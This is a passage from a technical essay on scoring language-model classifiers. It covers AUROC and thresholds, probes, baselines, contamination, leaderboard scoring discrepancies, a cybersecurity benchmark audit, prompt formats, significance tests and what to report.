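In an invented set of 200 film reviews, half are positive. The model's log-odds margins for Yes are close to −0.2 for the positive reviews (all between −0.4 and −0.1) and close to −1.5 for the negative ones (all between −1.8 and −1.2). Every margin is below zero, so the model answers No for every review.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers of Yes | 0 of 200 |
| Accuracy | 50% |
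| AUROC, positive against negative reviews | 1.0 |
| Accuracy with the threshold at −0.85 | 100% |

Pairing each positive review with each negative one gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs. The positive review has the higher margin in all of them, so the AUROC is 10,000 / 10,000 = 1.0.

With an accuracy of 50 per cent, this classifier is useless as it stands, since it gives every review the same label. The AUROC shows that the model can nevertheless tell good reviews from bad ones, because its margins contain everything needed to separate the two classes.

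The AUROC also doesn't show that anyone could have found the right threshold without labels, although batch calibration would have found it here because the classes are equally common. It doesn't rule out a shortcut either. If every positive review happened to be longer than every negative one, a model that reacted only to length could also score 1.0.

#### A real case

Zhan and colleagues' results have the same problem in a less extreme form. The table shows averages over the 11 types of cancer. About 16 per cent of the patients died.

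| Method | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, deaths against survivors | Patients predicted to die (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | 83.6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Zero-shot, labels unexplained | 46.9 | 0.828 | 68.8 |
| Zero-shot, labels explained | 75.1 | 0.858 | 35.7 |
| Five random solved examples | 82.7 | 0.809 | 18.4 |
| Five solved examples from similar patients | 82.8 | 0.818 | 18.1 |
| Zero-shot, labels explained, fitted thresholds | 86.5 | 0.858 | 8.9 |

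When the prompt doesn't explain the labels, the model is far less accurate than a rule that always predicts survival, but it still ranks patients by risk quite well. Adding solved examples to the better prompt raises accuracy by almost eight points but makes the ranking worse. The examples mostly make the model predict death less often, which raises accuracy because most patients survive.

The most accurate method in the table misses more of the patients who will die than a less accurate one does. Zhan and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths and the share of survivals that a method gets right. It was 0.75 for the zero-shot prompt with explained labels and 0.65 after they fitted the thresholds to maximise ordinary accuracy. A threshold that does well on one measure can therefore do badly on another, so the evaluator has to decide which mistakes matter.

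If a product shows users the model's plain Yes or No, accuracy at the default threshold of zero is the number to report, because that is the threshold users get. Low accuracy at that threshold is still a poor reason to deny that the model has the ability.

### Does the internal state contain a better answer?

The margin may itself leave out information that the model has. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier that they train on the model's internal state while leaving the model unchanged. The comparison is easy to misread, because the model's own answer already works much like a probe. If h is the final layer's state at the final position, and w(Yes) and w(No) are the rows of the output head for the two labels, then

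m = z(Yes) − z(No) = (w(Yes) − w(No)) · h.

A linear probe instead calculates

s = a · h + b,

where training on labelled items sets the direction a and the constant b. The model's own answer uses a direction that nobody fitted to this task, and its constant is zero.

In the example with 200 reviews, a probe could keep the model's own direction, learn only b = 0.85, and score 100 per cent against the model's 50. The model's margin already contained all the information behind this gain, though the gain could look like hidden knowledge. A fair comparison therefore uses AUROC, or fits a threshold for the model's margin on the same labels as the probe.

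Zhan and colleagues compared a linear probe with the model's zero-shot answer by AUROC. The probe, trained on 8,126 patient records, scored only 0.011 higher, so in this case the answer contained nearly everything that a linear probe could find.

#### Large gaps and what may cause them

Other studies report much larger gaps. Choo and colleagues trained probes on 1,600 requests to recognise three properties, such as whether a request requires outside information. For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got all three right for 94.0 per cent of the test requests. The model's own answers, after four solved examples, were substantially less accurate. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes for all four models tested also beat the best classifier based on words or sentence embeddings, by about 20 to 24 points. So the internal states contain more than the surface wording. However, a probe can learn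 rules such as the literal-verb rule far more thoroughly from 1,600 labelled requests than the model can from four examples, which probably explains some of the gap.

A probe's score also depends on its size. Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026), in *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, trained probes that drew on every token and layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and tried about 100 configurations per dataset. The model and what it knew stayed the same, but F1 on toxic messages was 73.5 for a probe with about 3,000 parameters, 80.5 for one with 100,000 and 84.5 for one with 35 million.

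Zhang and Zhong's emotion data suggest that the gap shrinks as models grow. This table shows accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Prompted answer | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 51.0 | 71.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.0 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.4 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.7 | 80.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.1 | 74.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8 | 77.2 |

Zhang and Zhong take this as a sign that larger models can already express most of what they represent. That seems plausible, but the probes may also have learned Qwen3-32B's labelling habits. The prompted figures also leave out unreadable replies. If the 6.4 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that were unreadable counted as wrong, its accuracy would be about 72 per cent and the gap about five points.

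#### Which output is the probe compared with?

Whether models appear to know more than they express can depend on the scoring method. In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) took the average difference between the internal states for correct and incorrect answers to 50 questions, and used it as a direction for choosing answers. Across twelve models and three knowledge benchmarks, this method did worse than the best lettered output in all 36 combinations, by 3.4 to 26.0 points. It did better than cloze scoring, which rates the answer text instead of a letter, in 34 of the 36, so a researcher who had tried only cloze scoring could have reported hidden knowledge in those combinations.

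The exception was TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, where the internal direction scored higher than the output in eleven of the twelve models, by up to 41.3 points. It had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B.

Probes that had little chance to learn the task from labels give better evidence that a model holds information it doesn't express. In *Revealing economic facts* (2025), a linear probe trained on only a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers, even for a model that reasons at length. The researchers could also improve on the written answers without any labels for the statistic being estimated, by transferring what they had learned from other statistics. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a model's internal scores identify an answer perfectly, yet the model is very unlikely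 to write it even once in many attempts.

A successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects, as *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) points out. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding internal states to signals from the output raised the AUROC for distinguishing wrong answers from right ones by between 0.0016 and 0.0596.

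These results make me doubt that a large hidden ability lies behind most low zero-shot scores, at least for larger models and ordinary classification. Models can contain information that their answers don't express, but before crediting a model with it, a researcher should fit a threshold to the model's own margin, try better label words, and train an equally powerful classifier on the text alone.

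### Is one forward pass the relevant condition?

A one-token score leaves out whatever the model could work out in writing, which made a large difference in Westerhoff and colleagues' maths tests.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives some evidence of what direct answers lack. The researchers copied internal states from runs in which a model reasoned in writing into runs in which it answered directly. On average, 17 per cent of the copied states recovered the answer for Llama 3.1 8B, and 28 per cent did for Qwen 2.5 7B. In those cases, the direct run lacked the intermediate work and could produce the answer once it had a state from the reasoning. Most of the copied states didn't help, so a single state usually can't replace the reasoning.

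Whether it is fair to restrict a model to a one-token answer depends on the claim being tested. A company that wants to sort a million messages with one pass each should test the model that way, and the score then directly measures the product's accuracy. Someone who claims that a model can't detect phishing emails should let it reason before answering, since anyone who needed the answer would do so.

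### Baselines for an accuracy of 80 per cent

The lowest baseline is chance, which is 50 per cent with two equally likely answers. On 200 reviews, a model that guesses will usually score between 43 and 57 per cent. Always choosing the most common class often gives a higher baseline. If 90 per cent of emails are harmless, a classifier with 80 per cent accuracy does worse than one that labels every email harmless. In Zhan and colleagues' study, the prompts with similar patients beat always predicting survival in only three of the eleven types of cancer.

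Another baseline removes the text the model is supposed to judge. For film reviews this adds little, because every prompt becomes identical and the score is the share of reviews in whichever class the model picks. The baseline is much more useful when an item has several parts. On TruthfulQA, Armstrong and colleagues fitted a direction to the answers without their questions, and it kept 96 per cent of the accuracy, so high accuracy on such a test doesn't require matching an answer to its question.

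A small trained classifier shows how much of the task simple methods can handle. Zhan and colleagues trained logistic regressions on weighted word counts, using 264 to 1,733 labelled records for each cancer. The zero-shot prompt with explained labels had an AUROC only 0.014 higher, a difference that wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. That is impressive for a method that uses no labelled training records, but the score is weak evidence of clinical reasoning because a classifier based on word counts does almost as well.

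A fine-tuned model is a stricter comparison than guessing. Meyoyan and Del Corro list an F1 of 82.2 on toxic messages for a 780-million-parameter model trained on the same dataset, and 68.3 for GPT-4 without such training. The two scores come from different earlier papers, and GPT-4 is now old, but they show why beating guessing is a low standard when labelled data exist.

### Has the model seen the answers?

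A model's training data may have included the test items, with or without their labels. This is called contamination, and it can raise the score without making the model any better at classification. Film reviews are an obvious risk. The widely used IMDB dataset dates from 2011 and SST-2 from 2013, so copies of both were public before chat models existed.

Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers act in good faith. In their review, 42.6 per cent of benchmarks reused some data from existing ones. They cite evidence that models do significantly worse on new questions written to resemble those in GSM8K, so contamination has probably raised scores on GSM8K itself. They recommend keeping some test items private and checking whether the source material appears in common training data.

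Outsiders can rarely check whether a commercial model saw the test items during training. Trott and colleagues call this virtually impossible with closed models, which is one reason they used open ones. But developers can release a model's weights without publishing its training data, so outsiders can't always check open models either. The test passages Trott and colleagues used came from a 2023 study, so newer models could have seen them.

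New or restricted texts are less likely to be in a model's training data. Hu and Levy built part of their test from news articles published in one week of March 2023, after their models' training data ended. Zhan and colleagues used hospital notes that only approved researchers can access, so the notes are unlikely to be in an ordinary web collection.

An evaluator can check for contamination by comparing a model's accuracy on an old dataset of film reviews with its accuracy on reviews published after its training ended. Suppose it scores 90 per cent on the old reviews and 80 per cent on the new ones. The new reviews might be harder. A small classifier trained on separate reviews can help to check this, because it has seen neither test set. If it does equally well on both, contamination becomes the more likely explanation, and 80 per cent is the better estimate of what the model can do.

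## Comparing models and reporting the score

In 2023, users of the Open LLM Leaderboard noticed that Meta's LLaMA models scored much lower on MMLU there than in Meta's paper, although both sets of scores came from the same questions. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face traced the gap to the evaluation code. The three programs in common use each turned a model's output into a score differently.

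All three gave the model five solved examples and ended the prompt with "Answer:". The wording differed only slightly; for example, one left out the line that names the subject. They differed more in what they compared. In an invented example, the right answer is A. After "Answer:", the model gives the word "Zygote" a probability of 0.30, the letter A 0.28 and the letter C 0.20. After the letter, it gives the rest of option A's text a probability of 0.01 and the rest of option C's text 0.05.

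| Program | What it compared | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Original MMLU code | the probabilities of the four letters | A, by 0.28 to 0.20 (right) |
| HELM, from Stanford | the model's most probable next token with the right letter | "Zygote" (wrong) |
| lm-evaluation-harness, version of January 2023 | the probability of each whole answer, letter and text together | C, by 0.0100 to 0.0028 (wrong) |

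Hugging Face ran all three on the same models. These are some of the scores in per cent:

| Model | Original | HELM | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA 30B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
| LLaMA 7B | 35.1 | 33.9 | 34.2 |
| Falcon 7B | 25.4 | 27.8 | 35.0 |

Falcon 40B came first with the harness and third with the other two programs. The original code and HELM gave nearly the same scores, so ignoring words like "Zygote" made little difference, probably because the five examples had taught the models to answer with a letter. Scoring the whole answer had a much larger effect. It lowered the strong models' scores and raised Falcon 7B's from about chance to 35 per cent, which fits Bondielli and colleagues' results for small models.

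Contributors to the harness then changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began to re-score the leaderboard. A second version followed in June 2024. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains the changes, which included MMLU-Pro in place of MMLU, support for chat templates and a new scale on which guessing earns 0 and a perfect score 100:

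normalised score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance).

This probably explains the strange figure pankajmathur complained about. With ten options, a normalised score of 1.38 corresponds to an accuracy of about 11.2 per cent, still barely better than guessing.

Hugging Face corrected the leaderboard's scoring again in February 2025. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, it re-scored 3,751 submissions because its program had rejected correct maths answers over their formatting, and some models moved more than 200 places in the overall ranking. In March 2025, the user burtenshaw announced on Hugging Face's site that the leaderboard had been retired. *OpenEvals*, the page of Hugging Face's evaluation team, now lists it as an archived project that evaluated over 11,000 models.

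### The cybersecurity audit

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues found the same kind of problem on a larger scale in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (September 2026). They audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with 48,662 questions, using ten models. They rebuilt each benchmark's evaluation from its paper and code, changed one setting at a time where they could, and then reran everything through a common pipeline. This pipeline used each model's own chat template, always took the most probable token, allowed enough tokens for reasoning, and had another language model read the answers.

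The most striking results came from RedSage-Bench, a set of 30,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers scored the eight open models both by comparing the log-probabilities of the option letters and by extracting answers from generated text with a fixed search pattern. The last column averages the five parts of the benchmark under the common pipeline. All figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Model | Log-probability | Generated text | Common pipeline |
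|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 86.6 | 45.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.2 | 85.9 | 87.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8 | 85.1 | 85.1 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.7 | 25.5 | 84.7 |
| Primus-Nemotron 70B | 84.1 | 85.9 | 85.7 |
| Primus-Merged 8B | 73.8 | 79.0 | 75.1 |
| Foundation-Sec 8B | 74.4 | 78.2 | 75.4 |
| RedSage-Qwen3 8B | 84.2 | 85.3 | 84.8 |

Gemma 4 is the best of the eight models when they are scored by log-probability, and Qwen3.6 is the second worst. When they are scored by generated text, Qwen3.6 ties for first place and Gemma 4 is second worst. The two are less than half a point apart under the common pipeline. An evaluator who had used only one of the first two methods would have reported a gap of 27 or 40 points between two models that are about equally good at these questions.

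For most of the other models, the choice made little difference. The median gap between the two methods was 2.8 points. But a small gap doesn't show that the scores are right. GPT-OSS scored close to chance with both methods, compared with 84.7 per cent under the common pipeline, probably because it always reasons before it answers and neither method allowed for that.

Which method gives a higher score can depend on the benchmark, not just the kind of model. On MMLU's 100 computer security questions, Qwen3.6 scored 80.0 per cent by log-probability and 57.0 per cent by generated text, but on RedSage-Bench it scored higher by generated text.

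#### A perfect score from two answers

In another benchmark, CTI-Bench, models match descriptions of software vulnerabilities to a standard catalogue of weaknesses. Gemma 4 scored 100 per cent on its 1,000 questions because the program found a readable answer in only two replies, both correct, and excluded the other 998. Many of the excluded replies were a number repeated over and over. Dividing by all 1,000 questions gives a score of 0.2 per cent. The common pipeline gave 70.9 per cent.

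Several other errors were just as simple. RedSage-Bench's own settings stopped generation at the first line break, which Qwen3.6 reached while it was still reasoning, so it scored zero. SecEval limited replies to five tokens, but the interface for GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16. The program then searched the error messages for option letters, which produced a score of 0.3 per cent. With a limit of 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4 per cent. CyberMetric showed the answer format as "ANSWER: X", and four models took the X literally or failed in other ways. Foundation-Sec scored 1.0 per cent on CyberMetric, while the median for models without this problem was 91.9 per cent.

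#### What happened to the rankings

Nine of the ten models moved by at least three ranks on at least one benchmark when the researchers switched to the common pipeline. The exception was GPT-5.4, but the published rank changes are consistent only if its old SecEval rank comes from the repaired score. With the original score of 0.3 per cent, it would have moved from last place to first.

On the MMLU security questions, the old and new rankings had a correlation of −0.47, so models that had ranked high tended to rank low afterwards. The correlation was 0.03 on SecEval and between 0.42 and 0.73 on the other six benchmarks. The four models specialised for cybersecurity all fell three to seven places on the MMLU questions, so their old ranks gave little reason to choose them.

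Rank changes somewhat exaggerate the disorder, because Gemma 4 rose by three to seven places on every benchmark and each model it overtook dropped a place without doing any worse. The researchers also resampled the questions 5,000 times to see whether chance could explain the changes, and each move of three or more places kept its direction in at least 97.7 per cent of the samples. However, they held the old ranking fixed, so the test doesn't account for chance in the old scores.

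Berriche and colleagues chose cybersecurity partly because errors are easy to spot there, and they didn't test whether other fields have as many. Of the 72 benchmark settings they checked, 36 had no documented value and eight had documentation that disagreed with the code. They had to fill such gaps themselves, so some of the "original" scores depend on their choices. They also ran each model only once and used a language model as judge, although a second judge agreed with 99.6 per cent of its verdicts. They present their pipeline as a way to find errors and accept that other choices, including log-probability scoring, are defensible. They measured whether scores are reliable, which doesn't establish construct validity.

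### Models that are hard to compare

Most of the audit's mistakes were avoidable. Some comparisons remain difficult even when the code works as intended, because the models need different things to answer.

#### Base models and chat models

Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026), in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*, tested 41 open models with up to 9 billion parameters on sorting requests by what the user wants, such as setting an alarm. In all six pairs where they could compare a base model with its instruction-tuned version, the tuned model scored higher, by 1.2 to 9.5 points on average across the datasets. But a reply counted as correct only if it matched the label, apart from small differences such as punctuation. Tuning teaches models to reply in the requested form, so some of the gain may come from following the format rather than from better classification.

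The second Open LLM Leaderboard included an opposite result. On GPQA, a test of expert science questions with four options, Llama-3-70B-Instruct had a normalised score of 4.92, while its base model scored 19.67. These scores correspond to accuracies of about 28.7 and 39.8 per cent. Hugging Face wondered whether tuning had damaged the model's expert knowledge. A prompt format that suited the tuned model badly could also have lowered its score.

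Three runs would help to tell these explanations apart: the base model with a plain prompt, the chat model with the same prompt, and the chat model with its own template. If the chat model scores below the base model with the plain prompt but matches it with the template, the format explains the gap. If the chat model scores lower with both, lost knowledge becomes more plausible.

#### Reasoning models

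Ganesh and colleagues limited every reply to 20 tokens. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, used all 20 before it reached an answer and scored 0.000 on MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant. Ganesh and colleagues kept the model in the ranking because all models had the same limit, but they state that the score doesn't measure its ability to classify. A larger reasoning model scored 0.686 with the same limit.

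Readers who see only the ranking will probably take the 0.000 as a measure of the model's ability. A table that includes reasoning models should show scores with and without reasoning in separate columns, report the number of tokens used, and leave a cell empty where a model can't run in that mode.

#### Hosted models without log-probabilities

When Claude is used through OpenAI's software library, the log-probability field in its replies is always empty, according to Anthropic's Chinese documentation, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*. The English version, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, adds that the interface silently ignores most unsupported fields. A script that asks Claude for log-probabilities may therefore run without an error and return nothing to score.

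OpenAI's models differ in whether they return log-probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message that reasoning models don't support log-probabilities, and expects the same error from nearly the whole GPT-5 series. In another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user shows a request to the older GPT-4.1 nano for the 20 most probable tokens and confirms that it works. Forum posts go out of date quickly, so it is best to send one test request to the exact model before planning a study around its probabilities.

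If probabilities are unavailable for some models, scoring written answers is the only method that covers every model. The evaluator can add a second column with one-token scores for the open models. Combining log-probability scores for open models with written-answer scores for the rest in a single column doesn't work, because a gap between two rows could then come from the method. The results for Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 are a reason not to assume that the method's effect is small.

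Hosted models can also change after the test. Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation* warns against assuming that an old score still holds for a closed model, which is a good reason to report the exact model name and the date of the run.

### The same prompt for everyone, or each model's own format?

The reason to give every model the same prompt is that evaluators then can't favour one by giving it a better prompt. Mai and Liang's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, about Stanford's MMLU leaderboard, describes what happens without this rule. Google had compared Gemini Ultra's score from an elaborate method with GPT-4's score from ordinary five-example prompting. The elaborate method raised Gemini's score from 83.7 to 90.04 per cent.

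Mai and Liang wanted to give every model the same prompt but couldn't. The interface for Claude 2 rejected any prompt that didn't follow its own conversation format. Claude 3 accepted the standard prompt but answered in full sentences, so they added an instruction to reply with a single letter. They also scored the written letter instead of its probability, because several interfaces no longer returned probabilities. Their results differed from the developers' by up to five percentage points. They measured 73.5 per cent for Claude 2.1 and 82.4 per cent for GPT-4, while the developers reported 78.5 and 86.4 per cent.

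The reason to use each model's native format is that the same string can suit one model and not another. The drawback is that a mistake in one template lowers only that model's score.

#### Two recent answers

Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) score every model on the answer letter it writes in *INCLUDE-2.0*, a benchmark of over 220,000 exam questions in 91 languages. They rejected log-probabilities because several commercial models don't provide them, and because tokenization and label length can bias them. They admit that an answer marked wrong may then reflect a failure to follow the format rather than missing knowledge, but argue that a model that can't follow such an instruction is of little practical use.

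That is reasonable for a test of finished products, but it makes one of their results harder to interpret. The best open model, Gemma 4 31B, scored 67.3 per cent, 12.4 points below the best commercial model. It is also the model whose written answers went so badly wrong on RedSage-Bench. Romanou and colleagues used a different prompt, which may have worked well, but a count of unreadable replies for each model would show how much of the gap comes from the format.

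The OLMES suite, an evaluation program from the research institute Ai2, instead fixes a format for each task. Daras, Papachristou and colleagues (2026) used it in *Ambient LLMs* to measure how fine-tuning changes a model. Four of their eight tasks used plain prompts and four used the chat template. MMLU used a plain prompt with five solved examples and was scored by log-likelihood. IFEval, which tests instruction following, used a chat prompt, and the model wrote a reply.

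This mix of prompt formats suits each task, but it can affect conclusions about tuning. After ordinary fine-tuning, the four Qwen3 models in the study lost 1.3 to 3.7 points on MMLU, which used a plain prompt, and gained 10.6 to 30.8 points on IFEval, which used the chat template. The formats could contribute to both changes, since a plain prompt suits a base model and the chat template suits a tuned one. They can't be the whole explanation, because the tuned models also did worse on PopQA, a test of factual knowledge that used the chat template. Daras and colleagues seem right that the models forgot something, but the MMLU loss might be larger or smaller with a chat prompt.

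Even a fixed suite needs exceptions. The Llama model in the study produced degenerate output until the researchers enabled the start token used in its training.

A sensible compromise is to give every model the same question, definitions and list of permitted answers inside its own chat template. If a model needs an extra instruction, as Claude 3 did, the evaluator should add that instruction to every other model's prompt too.

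### How much of a difference is chance?

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 film reviews correctly. Another random sample of reviews would give a slightly different figure. The standard error of an accuracy p on n items is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1000) ≈ 0.0126,

and 1.96 times this gives a 95 per cent interval of about 2.5 points either way, from 77.5 to 82.5 per cent. With 200 reviews, the interval would be 5.5 points either way.

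The formula assumes that the reviews are a random sample. Ganesh and colleagues took the first 500 items of most datasets, which is convenient but not random. In ATIS, a set of questions about air travel, the most common class made up 74.6 per cent of those 500 items and 70.8 per cent of the full test set.

The interval also accounts only for uncertainty from the choice of reviews. Its formula doesn't account for the prompt, so the interval would be just as narrow even if another wording of the question lowered accuracy to 60 per cent.

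#### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose a second model, B, gets 770 of the same 1,000 reviews right. Its interval runs from about 74.4 to 79.6 per cent and overlaps with that of the first model, A. The overlap doesn't show whether the difference is due to chance, because both models classified the same reviews and an unusually hard sample would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison accounts for this by using only the reviews on which exactly one model is right.

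Let a be the number that only A gets right and b the number that only B gets right. The difference in accuracy is (a − b) / n, with a standard error of

√(a + b − (a − b)² / n) / n.

McNemar's test divides (a − b)² by a + b. A result above 3.84 is significant at the usual 5 per cent level. Two invented cases have the same accuracies and different conclusions:

| | Models make similar mistakes | Models make different mistakes |
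|---|---|---|
| Both right | 730 | 620 |
| Only A right (a) | 70 | 180 |
| Only B right (b) | 40 | 150 |
| Both wrong | 160 | 50 |
| Difference, with 95% interval | 3.0 points (1.0 to 5.0) | 3.0 points (−0.6 to 6.6) |
| McNemar's statistic | 900 / 110 = 8.2 | 900 / 330 = 2.7 |

The lead is very unlikely to be chance in the first case, but it could be in the second. Readers can't tell which case applies from the two accuracies alone, so evaluators should publish a and b, or the answers to every item.

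Test samples are often too small to detect real differences between models. Ganesh and colleagues ran McNemar's test on the five most accurate models on MASSIVE, using 500 requests, and none of the ten pairs differed significantly. The five may still differ in accuracy. The most accurate one scored 71.8 per cent, with an interval of almost four points either way, so a sample of 500 requests could easily miss a real difference of two or three points.

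Some datasets also can't separate models because most models score high on them. On SNIPS, which has only seven kinds of request, 32 of the 41 models scored above 80 per cent. BLOOM-7B reached 91.4 per cent there, although its average across all the datasets was only 0.208 on a scale from 0 to 1.

#### Trying several wordings

Changing the prompt can shift a score by far more than two or three points. Berriche and colleagues tested ten models on identifying attack techniques, using a prompt with no solved examples, one with four examples, and one with an instruction to reason step by step. The gap between a model's best and worst score had a median of 7 points and reached 40. These prompts differed by more than wording, and the program read only the last line of each reply, so some of the gap reflects where the model put its answer. In the cancer study by Zhan and colleagues, the scores from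 two zero-shot prompts were 28 points apart.

Small changes to the text being classified can also reorder models. On MASSIVE, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 71.8 per cent and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 62.4. When Ganesh and colleagues added random typing errors, Qwen2 lost 11.7 points and Qwen2.5 only 1.3, which erased Qwen2's nine-point lead and put Qwen2.5 slightly ahead. They tried only one random set of errors, so the final order is uncertain.

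An evaluator can deal with this by writing several reasonable prompts before looking at any results and running all of them. Here are models A and B again, in the first of the two cases above, with four more invented wordings:

| Wording | A, accuracy (%) | B, accuracy (%) | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| 2 | 76 | 78 | −2 |
| 3 | 82 | 76 | 6 |
| 4 | 71 | 77 | −6 |
| 5 | 79 | 79 | 0 |
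| **Mean** | **77.6** | **77.4** | **0.2** |
| **Range** | **71 to 82** | **76 to 79** | **−6 to 6** |

With the first wording alone, A had a statistically significant lead. Across all five wordings, the average difference is 0.2 points, with a 95 per cent interval from −5.5 to 5.9. The standard deviation of the five differences is 4.6, and dividing it by √5 and multiplying by 2.78, the t value for five observations, gives the margin of 5.7. The interval is only a rough guide because it treats the five wordings as a random sample of all reasonable ones, which they never quite are.

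The results that matter depend on the claim. A company that will use only wording 1 can rely on the first row. The table as a whole doesn't support the broader claim that A is better at judging film reviews. Reporting each model's best wording would put A ahead by 82 to 79, but that favors the model whose scores vary more between wordings.

### What to report

Berriche and colleagues recommend publishing a pipeline card for each task, because tasks within one benchmark often use different prompts and scoring rules. The card covers the data, prompt, generation settings, answer extraction, scoring, averaging and known weaknesses, and they want it to be machine-readable. The table below adapts this card to one-token classification and continues the invented comparison of models A and B.

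| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often model A's one-token answer matches human labels for English film reviews, without reasoning or solved examples |
| Model | Model A, chat-tuned, 8 billion parameters, 16-bit; exact version of the weights and date of the run |
| Data | 1,000 reviews drawn at random from a collection published after the model's training ended; 500 positive, 500 negative |
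| Prompt | Full text of all five wordings, written before the first run; wording 1 named in advance as the main one; no system message |
| Template | The model's own, with its version; thinking switched off; no prefill; final token is the line break after the assistant marker |
| Label tokens | "Yes" for positive and "No" for negative, without a leading space; token IDs listed; other spellings not counted |
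| Decision rule | Yes if the log-odds margin is above zero; no bias correction |
| Items counted | All 1,000; no item left out |
| Label mass | Median 0.97; below 0.50 for 12 reviews |
| Check against written replies | 6 mismatches in a random sample of 200, or 3% (95% interval 1.4 to 6.4) |
| Accuracy, main wording | 80.0% (95% interval 77.5 to 82.5, for the choice of reviews only) |
| Accuracy by class | 73.0% of positive and 87.0% of negative reviews; the model answered Yes 430 times |
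| Accuracy, all wordings | Mean 77.6%, range 71 to 82 |
| Baselines | 50% for always giving the same answer; 74% for a word-count classifier trained on other reviews |
| Comparison with model B | Same reviews, wordings and rule, in B's own template; A ahead by 3.0 points with wording 1 (1.0 to 5.0) and by 0.2 on average over five wordings (−5.5 to 5.9) |
| Published files | Finished prompts, both label logits and the label mass for every item, written replies, code with version numbers |

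The logits for every item are worth saving because they let a reader try another threshold, calculate an AUROC or run a paired comparison with a new model without running model A again. Changing the prompt or the template still requires a new run.

The evaluator could summarize such a study by saying that A and B were about equally accurate over five wordings of the question, at 77.6 and 77.4 per cent, but that A's accuracy depended more on the wording than B's.
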